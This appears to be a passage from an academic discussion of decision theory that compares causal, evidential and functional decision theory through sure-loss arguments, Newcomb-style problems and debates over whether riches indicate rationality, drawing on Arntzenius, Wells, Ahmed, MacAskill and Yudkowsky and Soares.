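Her valuations on Monday are still odd. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to buy either box, and that the seller never predicts she will buy neither. Each box then has an even chance of being full, so she would value binding herself on Monday to buying box 1 at 50 cents, and the same goes for box 2. But she values being free to choose between them on Tuesday at −25 cents. The values differ because she treats binding herself now as an intervention that doesn't affect the boxes' contents, but treats Tuesday's choice as an event correlated with the prediction, as an outside observer would.

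An evidential decision theorist would also pay on Monday if she knew she would be following CDT by Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that the expected purchase, not the use of CDT on Monday, creates the opportunity to take her money.

### Foreseen losses and foreseen regrets

Evidential agents can foresee their own losses too. In an example from Arntzenius, Mary must bet on each of a series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and she knows that the Yankees win 90% of them. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. On average, the Yankees bet gains 70 cents and the Red Sox bet loses 70 cents. But before each bet, a perfect predictor tells Mary whether she will win it. Whichever she hears, as an evidential decision theorist she bets on the Red Sox, because she would rather win $2 than $1 and lose $1 than $2. She therefore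 loses an average of 70 cents a game.

Mary's plan is not dominated, because it does better whenever the Red Sox win. But she can see in advance that the announcements will cost her money, so she would pay not to hear them. If a causal decision theorist takes "the Yankees win" and "the Red Sox win" as the states, they ignore the announcements and always bet on the Yankees.

Arntzenius thinks that Mary violates a principle he calls *Weak Desire Reflection*. Under this principle, if an agent is only going to learn new evidence, the value she now gives an act should equal the average of the values she expects to give it later. Causal decision theory satisfies the principle when the states are detailed enough to settle what each act would lead to. The causal value of an act is then Σ P(s) × u(a, s). Evidence changes only the probabilities P(s), and a rational agent's current probability for a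 state equals the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. Evidential decision theory uses P(s | a) instead, and an agent's current conditional probabilities need not equal the average of those she expects to have later. *Desire Reflection*, a blog post about this argument, offers a proof that agents with well-behaved beliefs satisfy a reflection principle for desires. However, that principle concerns the value of an act on the supposition that the agent will later give the act a certain value, so the proof does not show that Mary satisfies Arntzenius's version.

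Causal decision theory's compliance does not protect the buyer on Monday, because she expects no new evidence about the boxes and is paying to avoid her own choice between them.

Arntzenius has a different complaint, that followers of causal decision theory can foresee regretting whatever they decide. In his version of Egan's example, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is. He starts with a 1% probability that he is one, so pressing has a causal expected utility of 8.9. But deciding to press would raise that probability to 90%, and pressing would then be worth −89 (Arntzenius prints −80). If Johnny decides not to press, pressing looks attractive again.

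Arntzenius recommends that Johnny revise his beliefs until he values the two options equally, much as Joyce's agent does in Death in Damascus. On these figures, he should end up with a probability of 1/11 that he is a psychopath and 10/99 that he will press. (Arntzenius gives 9/110 and 10/110, but pressing would then still be worth 1, so the options would not be equal.) This does not help the buyer. Her deliberation can settle when she is equally confident that she will buy each box, but both purchases then look worth at least 50 cents, and a seller who can predict how she will break the tie still profits.

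### Which plan would she have committed to?

A causalist could try to avoid the sure loss by evaluating plans instead of acts. Under what Oesterheld and Conitzer call *policy-CDT*, the buyer follows on Tuesday whatever plan she would have committed to on Monday. She does not pay the 20 cents, because refusing both offers dominates paying.

This increases her average loss. By Monday the seller has already made his prediction, so committing to buy one of the boxes still has a causal expected utility of at least 50 cents. She therefore refuses Monday's offer, buys a box on Tuesday and loses 25 cents on average. Her plan is no longer dominated, but she loses five cents more on average than with the dominated one. To refuse both offers, she would have to follow the plan she would have committed to before Sunday, when a commitment could still have influenced the prediction.

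So policy-CDT needs a rule for how early to suppose that the agent commits to a policy. One candidate is to use the time just before the first decision in the problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer object with a version of Newcomb's problem in which a predictor scans the agent on Friday and she faces the boxes on Saturday. If her first decision is on Saturday, she should take both boxes under this rule. But suppose that on Thursday she also decided whether to eat a peppermint. A commitment before that decision would have affected the scan, so under the same rule she should take one box. A causalist will find it hard to believe that the decision about the peppermint could make this difference.

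### Does the argument need a principle about plans?

The causalist's most direct reply is that on Monday the buyer cannot control Tuesday's choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a variant that they intend as a problem for policy-CDT, but it also supports this reply. In it, the buyer's wife shares his bank account and makes Monday's decision. She knows that he will buy a box if he can, so she pays 20 cents to prevent it. The couple is certain to lose money, but she has chosen the best option she had. The causalist can say the same of a buyer who makes both decisions but cannot control the second when making the first.

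She can add that a sure loss over time does not show that any single choice was irrational. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility also rely on sure losses, and that it would be odd to accept those arguments and ignore this one. But they admit that philosophers have not settled what such losses show when an agent makes several decisions over time.

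They also consider the reply that a causal agent's perspective rightly changes over time. In Newcomb's problem it changes at the scan, when she loses causal influence over the box. Evidential decision theorists can't object to this, because with transparent boxes an evidential agent would pay to commit to one-boxing before she looked inside, but not afterwards. In the opt-out case, however, nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller has already made his prediction, and the buyer learns nothing about the boxes overnight.

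Whether the sure loss refutes CDT depends on what we require of plans. A causalist can agree that someone who chooses a plan once and for all should not pick a strictly dominated one, and that an agent should not follow a dominated plan if she would carry out the better one after adopting it. The buyer meets both requirements, since she cannot commit herself on Monday and knows that she would not go through with refusing both offers. To show that she is irrational, we need a stronger principle, that a rational agent's choices never add up to a plan that is dominated by another plan if she could have taken each step of that other plan when the time came.

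The stronger principle is close to policy dominance itself, and the causalist has some reason to reject it. Suppose a gambler pays a friend $5 to look after her bank card for the evening. She would have been $5 better off in every state if she had kept the card and not gambled, but the payment was sensible if she would otherwise have lost hundreds of dollars. The fault is in what she would have done later, and her payment is a symptom of it. Likewise, if the buyer is at fault, the fault is in Tuesday's purchase, and the argument against that purchase is the same as in the single-offer case. An evidential decision theorist cannot use the stronger principle either, because it also rules out paying for a commitment to one-box when the boxes are transparent. A defender of FDT who evaluates whole policies can use it consistently, but she cannot expect a causalist to accept it.

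Monday's choice does add something, because the expected loss of 25 cents is the causalist's own figure and she cannot dismiss it as a rival theory's arithmetic. She relies on it on Monday, sets it aside only while deciding which box to buy, and accepts it again as soon as she has paid. She can answer that the two figures measure different things, since −25 cents is what she expects from whatever she ends up doing and 50 cents is what a particular box is worth given what may already be in it. That is consistent, but it means she is willing to buy on Tuesday what she would pay on Monday to avoid buying.

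## Does success in Newcomb cases make dominance arguments unnecessary?

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers get than by whether they choose dominated acts. They think FDT does so well by this standard that nobody needs dominance to choose between theories. But a fair comparison of people's results has to hold some of their circumstances fixed, and the two sides already disagree about which ones. The claim that FDT does best is also a dominance claim, with theories as the options and decision problems as the states.

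### The argument from utility

Yudkowsky and Soares treat dominance as a fallback for when no theory is best at getting utility.

1. We need dominance to choose between decision theories only if no theory is best at getting utility.
2. Neither of the older theories is best, because CDT does badly in Newcomb's problem and EDT does badly in the smoking lesion problem.
3. FDT does at least as well as both of them in these two problems, and better than both in Parfit's hitchhiker.
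4. FDT seems to do at least as well as any rival in every fair problem, meaning roughly one in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in it.
5. So we do not need dominance to choose between decision theories.

This would not make dominance useless. Someone could adopt FDT because of its results and then use functional dominance to decide what to do.

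The smoking lesion is a poor example of EDT's failure, since Yudkowsky and Soares consider the problem unfair to evidential agents. Their Cosmic Ray Problem is a better one. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. An evidential agent who believes that she almost always takes $1 regards taking $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her. She therefore takes $1, and her belief about herself stays true. Causal and FDT agents take the $100.

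XOR Blackmail is another example. The table shows the expected outcome for a follower of each theory before anyone predicts her choice. The predictor in Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker's driver are both 99% accurate, and the house has a 10% chance of termites.

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| XOR Blackmail | −$100,000 | −$100,900 | −$100,000 |
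| Parfit's hitchhiker | −$990,000 | −$990,000 | −$10,990 |

FDT never does worse than either rival in these three problems, and it does better than each of them in two. A causal decision theorist can accept every figure in the table, but she denies that the first row shows that two-boxing is irrational.

### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

By 1981 one-boxers had turned the argument into a taunt. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells recounts David Lewis's report that they liked to ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis answered, as Gibbard and Harper had before him, that the predictor rewards irrational people in advance. A two-boxer usually leaves with $1,000 because the boxes held only $1,000.

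Yudkowsky and Soares attribute a version of this reply to Joyce. By their account, he argues that refraining from smoking in the smoking lesion problem is irrational because it cannot remove the lesion, and that one-boxing is irrational for the same reason, since it cannot put money in the box. He concludes that we should not think less of a two-boxer just because she has met someone who punishes rational people.

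Yudkowsky and Soares agree that one can always invent a problem that rewards a bad theory. They imagine an "alphabetical decision theory", under which an agent chooses whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who rewards exactly the people who follow it. We can dismiss the theory's success there because it does badly almost everywhere else. Similarly, a causalist can dismiss EDT's success in Newcomb's problem by citing its failures in other cases. But FDT does not share those failures, so she needs some other reason to call its followers irrational, and saying that the predictor rewards irrationality just assumes that they are.

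They also deny that the predictor rewards people for following a particular decision theory. She fills box B for anyone who will predictably take only that box, whatever their reasons, unlike someone who scans brains and punishes people who show signs of CDT. This is true, but I doubt it would satisfy a causalist, because the reward still depends on the prediction rather than on the act itself.

 The money is in place before the agent chooses, so the predictor has to go by something that was already true of her.

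Wells illustrates this with a problem he calls Bluecomb. An observer has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judged that the agent has blue eyes, and nothing otherwise. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and usually gets $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is richer, but she leaves $1,000 behind each time for no reason, and Green could not have done better. Wells concludes that we can't infer anything about people's rationality from their wealth when their opportunities are unequal.

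An FDT agent also takes both boxes in Bluecomb, so Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this. But Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans the agent's brain for a neural property E, which most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. He thinks one-boxers are richer because they have E, just as Blue is richer because of her eyes. If E has as little to do with an FDT agent's reasoning as her eye colour does, she takes both boxes and accepts Wells's explanation. If the scan works by revealing what her decision procedure would return, whether she has E depends on that output, and she denies that having E is just good luck. Wells treats everything an agent's present act cannot causally affect as part of her circumstances, so his explanation assumes the causal view of what to hold fixed.

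### What is being scored?

The argument from riches is easy to state in a way that begs the question. Wells considers the premise that an option is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. If the expected return of an option is the average payoff conditional on choosing it, this premise is the same as evidential decision theory. Similarly, if "getting the most utility" means choosing the output with the best expected results, FDT agents get the most utility by definition.

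Wells thinks one-boxers should argue instead that rational choice best explains why they are richer. But groups can differ in wealth for many reasons. As Schwarz points out, people who fly first class are richer than people who fly economy, and no decision theory recommends buying a first-class ticket for that reason.

The result can also depend on how we group people. Suppose that smoking is worth $1,000 to everyone, that half the population has the smoking lesion, and that in the general population exactly these people smoke. Smokers then average $11,000 and non-smokers $990,000, which seems to favour EDT. Now suppose we group people by the theory they follow instead, and half of each group has the lesion. The causal decision theorists all smoke and average $501,000, while the evidential decision theorists all refrain and average $500,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT gets more utility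 in this problem, so they cannot be comparing smokers with non-smokers in the general population.

Their measure would be more precise in a randomised trial that assigned theories to people before any predictor examined them. Lesions and blue eyes would be equally common in every group, but the predictors' forecasts would differ. Followers of FDT would do best in Newcomb's problem and as well as causal decision theorists in the lesion case and in Bluecomb. This seems a fair way to compare theories, and a causalist can accept the results, because having a theory before the prediction causally affects the forecast. But the trial measures the effect of having a theory, not the effect of taking one box after the predictor has left.

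MacAskill makes a related objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He finds several measures of success in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, including what FDT's followers get over time, what they would get on average if they faced a problem repeatedly, and what they would get in situations other than their actual one. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares most often ask which decision procedure it would be best to have. He compares this with chess, where delivering checkmate is what wins the game, but players who want to win follow rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT and EDT are meant as standards for judging acts, so it would not count against either theory if some other procedure had better results.

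MacAskill adds that if we are choosing a procedure, the best one depends on what the world is like. Nobody should follow FDT in a world where FDT's followers are burned at the stake. No human could constantly do the calculations that any of these theories requires, so the best procedure for us would be a set of rough rules. Yudkowsky and Soares can exclude the burning case as unfair, and they compare idealised agents because they expect more limited ones to have similar strengths and weaknesses. That is a reasonable way to compare the three theories, but it does not show that any of them is the best procedure for a person to use.

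Yudkowsky and Soares also ask us to imagine hearing that a beloved daughter follows FDT. They think everyone would welcome the news, and that it would be strange to have to hide the correct theory from her. A causalist can welcome the news if predictors have yet to examine the daughter. But judging a theory by whether we would welcome such news applies an evidential standard. MacAskill says that if his child might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she followed EDT, presumably because that would suggest she did not have the gene. Yudkowsky and Soares would not want her to choose a theory for that reason.

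Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Erica thinks that long-run riches are evidence of rationality when someone faces the same choice repeatedly and always chooses the same way. Chloe objects that this compares people who had different opportunities, and Erica presses her to say which comparison would be fair. One could answer that people's circumstances should be the same except for their choices and whatever depends on them. But "depends" might mean causal, probabilistic or subjunctive dependence, and each reading favours a different theory. The same ambiguity made causal dominance unsuitable as a neutral test.

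In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski defines success for UDT by expected value according to the agent's own prior, the same standard he uses to defend taking Left in Bomb. He adds that a decision problem should always specify how agents get into it, and that we should score agents on the whole process. This clarifies what UDT's defenders are claiming, but it won't persuade critics who deny that the earlier probabilities still matter.

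Recent work on machine learning has the same limitation. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) measure success by *regret*, the difference between the expected reward of the best policy and the reward the agent actually gets. Their agent can consider several hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and it chooses the option with the best worst-case expected reward. They report that it finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem and outperforms agents that follow classical decision theories. A two-boxer can accept this result, because one-boxing is optimal by definition if we compare whole policies and let the contents of box B vary with them.

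Whether worst-case reasoning favours one-boxing depends on what the agent knows about the predictor's accuracy. If she knows nothing about it, one-boxing might get her nothing, while two-boxing is sure to get her at least $1,000, so she should take both boxes. If she knows that the accuracy is at least 90%, one-boxing has an expected value of at least $900,000, while two-boxing might have an expected value of only $1,000, so she should take one box.

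Aryal and colleagues also cite a 2021 result by Bell and others about agents that learn the value of each act from experience. When the environment responds to its policy, such an agent can settle only on a policy that still looks best while the agent is following it. It can't settle on one-boxing, because an agent that reliably finds box B full would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. An agent that learns from its own rewards therefore need not end up with the policy that has the highest rewards.

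### Which problems are fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that FDT does best in every problem. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, or to people who follow EDT. Someone could also punish everyone who takes the $100 in the Cosmic Ray Problem. That would be bad for CDT agents, but it would not be evidence against CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to fair problems, and say they have been unable to construct one in which FDT loses to a rival.

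MacAskill considers this a weak argument unless FDT's proponents can define the class of fair problems and explain why it matters. They acknowledge in a footnote that a definition is hard to find. Suppose a game punishes anyone who acts as a copy of Fiona does, where Fiona is their name for an agent who follows FDT exactly. Players press a red or a green button and win $100 only if the copy presses the other one. Fiona always loses, because she and the copy run the same procedure. Carl, who follows CDT, might win.

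This problem seems unfair to Fiona, yet it meets the informal definition of fairness. If the copy presses red, any player gets $100 for pressing green and nothing for pressing red, so the payoff depends only on what the player does. Fiona can know all the rules and still lose. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should instead compare her result with Carl's in a game where he has to act differently from a copy of himself. But they don't know a general way to convert an unfair problem into its counterpart for another theory.

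One could require that the description of a fair problem not mention any particular agent or theory. The problem "Act differently from your own copy" would then be fair, and so would the twin prisoner's dilemma. But this rule would still allow a predictor to reward people for what they would do in some other problem. To exclude that, we have to say where one problem ends and another begins. In counterfactual mugging, Omega's payment on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads, so the problem is fair only if it includes both outcomes of the coin toss.

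The starting point matters even more in Bomb. If the problem begins before the prediction, an FDT agent does better on average than a causal agent, provided the harm is not too great. If it begins when the agent sees the bomb, the FDT agent burns to death and the causal agent loses $100. The FDT agent's beliefs are accurate in both versions, and nobody punishes her for her theory. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a reason to begin before the prediction, and anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs will think that a theory must also do well when the problem begins with the agent seeing the bomb.

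### Dominance between theories

Suppose we could define fair problems, and FDT did at least as well as its rivals in all of them and better in some. FDT would then statewise dominate its rivals, with fair problems as the states. Yudkowsky and Soares use "dominance" to mean something stronger, that one theory outperforms all others in every setting. They say this is impossible, but they hope to show a restricted version of it. Their case for doing without dominance arguments between acts therefore depends on a dominance argument between theories.

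The dominance argument for FDT has the usual advantage of not needing probabilities. If FDT never does worse than CDT in a fair problem, someone choosing between them does not have to know whether she is more likely to meet a blackmailer or a driver in the desert. If CDT did better in even one fair problem, she would have to weigh that problem against the others. The best theory might then depend on how often each problem arises, as MacAskill claims.

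It also has the usual condition, which the student in the exam case ignored, that someone choosing a theory may not treat the problems she will face as fixed if her choice affects them. Blackmailers, for instance, have more reason to approach people who will pay. This favours FDT, but people might also refuse to deal with someone because they dislike her theory, and then comparing the theories within each problem would not show which was better to have.

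A causalist would fill in the table of results differently. She thinks a fair comparison holds fixed whatever the agent's act cannot affect, which includes the contents of box B. By that measure, CDT gets $1,000 more than FDT in Newcomb's problem. It also gets $1,000 more when the hitchhiker reaches the city, and the two theories tie in XOR Blackmail, so CDT dominates FDT over the same three problems. Comparing theories instead of acts therefore doesn't resolve the original disagreement.

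### A test with equal opportunities

Lewis looked for a case in which two-boxers could turn the taunt against their opponents, and concluded there was none. Wells claims to have found one. He begins with a simple game in which a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The player must take the box, either for free or for $3,000. On average, people who take it for free gain $1,000 and people who pay lose $2,000. In this game, riches do reflect rationality, because the coin gives everyone the same chances.

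Wells then adds a predictor and a light. After the coin determines what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether the player will pay for the box and sets the light as follows.

| | Forecast: takes the box for free | Forecast: pays for the box |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque | On | On or off, by a coin toss |
| Bill | On or off, by a coin toss | Off |

The player may look at the light before she decides. If she prefers not to look, she must pay a fee of $2,000.

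Suppose the predictor is perfect and an evidential agent sees that the light is on. If she pays for the box, the predictor must have forecast that she would, and the light could then be on only if the box held a cheque. Paying is therefore worth $3,000. Taking the box for free is worth $2,667, because there is a one in three chance that it holds a bill. If the light is off, taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000, while paying means an average loss of $3,667, so she pays in both cases.

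But before she looks, she can see that this plan loses $2,000 on average, so she pays the fee, takes the box for free and loses only $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 on average. Wells shows that the two theories give the same verdicts when the predictor is 99% accurate. He concludes that evidential agents are poorer because they choose irrationally, and he rejects evidential decision theory.

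An FDT agent does as well as the causal agent. Her procedure's output may affect the light, but it does not affect what is in the box, so she can only lose by spending money. The plan of looking and taking the box for free does at least as well as every other plan in every state, and it is $2,000 better than the evidential agent's plan whether the box holds a cheque or a bill. This comparison is sound whether independence is defined causally, probabilistically or functionally, which makes it more persuasive than comparing how rich agents become in Newcomb's problem. Wells's case therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about FDT, but through a dominance argument.

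An evidential decision theorist could say that her only problem is that she cannot bind herself to take the box for free after looking. Wells replies that causal agents in this game cannot bind themselves either, so a shared inability does not explain why only one group loses money. This is a good reply, but it also works against causalists in another case. The causal buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday to stop herself buying a box on Tuesday also loses money because she cannot bind herself. An evidential agent in her place cannot bind herself either, yet she keeps the 20 cents by refusing both offers. The seller puts more money in a refuser's boxes, but that does not explain why she does better, because she never opens them. If Wells's game counts against EDT, the seller's offer seems to count against CDT. An FDT agent avoids both losses, provided the seller's prediction depends on her procedure.

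In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed defends EDT against Wells, arguing that Wells has not described a decision problem in which evidential agents end up poorer despite having the same opportunities. He says Wells's example could represent any of four problems, and that evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each, though typically with better opportunities. Ahmed also offers a case in which causal agents do worse with the same opportunities. If he is right, two-boxers lose their example against EDT, but the case for FDT does not depend on it. Ahmed's own case would count against FDT only if an FDT agent chose as a causal agent does there.

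Wells rejects an earlier attempt at such an example, Arntzenius's baseball case, in which Mary loses money by always betting on the Red Sox. Among people who have heard the same announcement from the predictor, those who bet on the Red Sox end up $1 better off than those who bet on the Yankees. Mary expects betting on the Red Sox to do worse before she hears the announcement, but not afterwards.

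A causal agent does not reliably avoid the loss either. Suppose she learns that she will lose and expects to bet on the Yankees. She must then expect the Yankees to lose, which makes the Red Sox look like the better bet. Wells shows that if she foresees this, she will pay a small fee to silence the predictor, just as Mary would. An FDT agent can instead compare whole policies. On average, always betting on the Yankees makes money and always betting on the Red Sox loses money, so she bets on the Yankees whatever she hears and has no reason to pay the fee.

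### What dominance still does for FDT

The $900 difference between paying and refusing in XOR Blackmail depends on the assumption that the house has a 10% chance of termites. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend refusing without specifying a probability, because paying would not make termites any less likely. This is a dominance argument, so it does not require a probability. A comparison of average results would have to cover every possible probability of termites to show the same thing.

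Dominance also reduces the number of policies an agent has to compare. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, she can use it to rule out two of the four policies without knowing how accurate the predictor is.

In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, ten people must each decide whether to spend $1,000 on voting, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote. Voting is better for a causal agent if the other nine vote and worse if they do not, so neither option causally dominates. If all ten follow CDT and have no prior reason to expect the others to vote, nobody votes. If all ten are FDT agents who know that they share a procedure, each compares $999,000 for voting with nothing for staying at home. Voting functionally dominates, so nobody has to estimate how likely the others are to vote. If the others might reason differently, an FDT agent does need a probability. Assuming that the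 others would not all vote if she stayed at home, she should vote if the chance that they all vote when she does is above one in a thousand.

The Cosmic Ray Problem shows that FDT sometimes lacks a dominance argument that CDT has. A causal agent holds fixed whether a ray has struck and compares acts, so taking $100 is $99 better either way. An FDT agent compares outputs, and a ray would reverse whatever her procedure returned. If it returns "take $100", she gets $100 without a ray and loses $999 with one. If it returns "take $1", she gets $1 without a ray and loses $900 with one. Neither output dominates, so she has to know that a ray is less likely than not before she can decide to take the $100.
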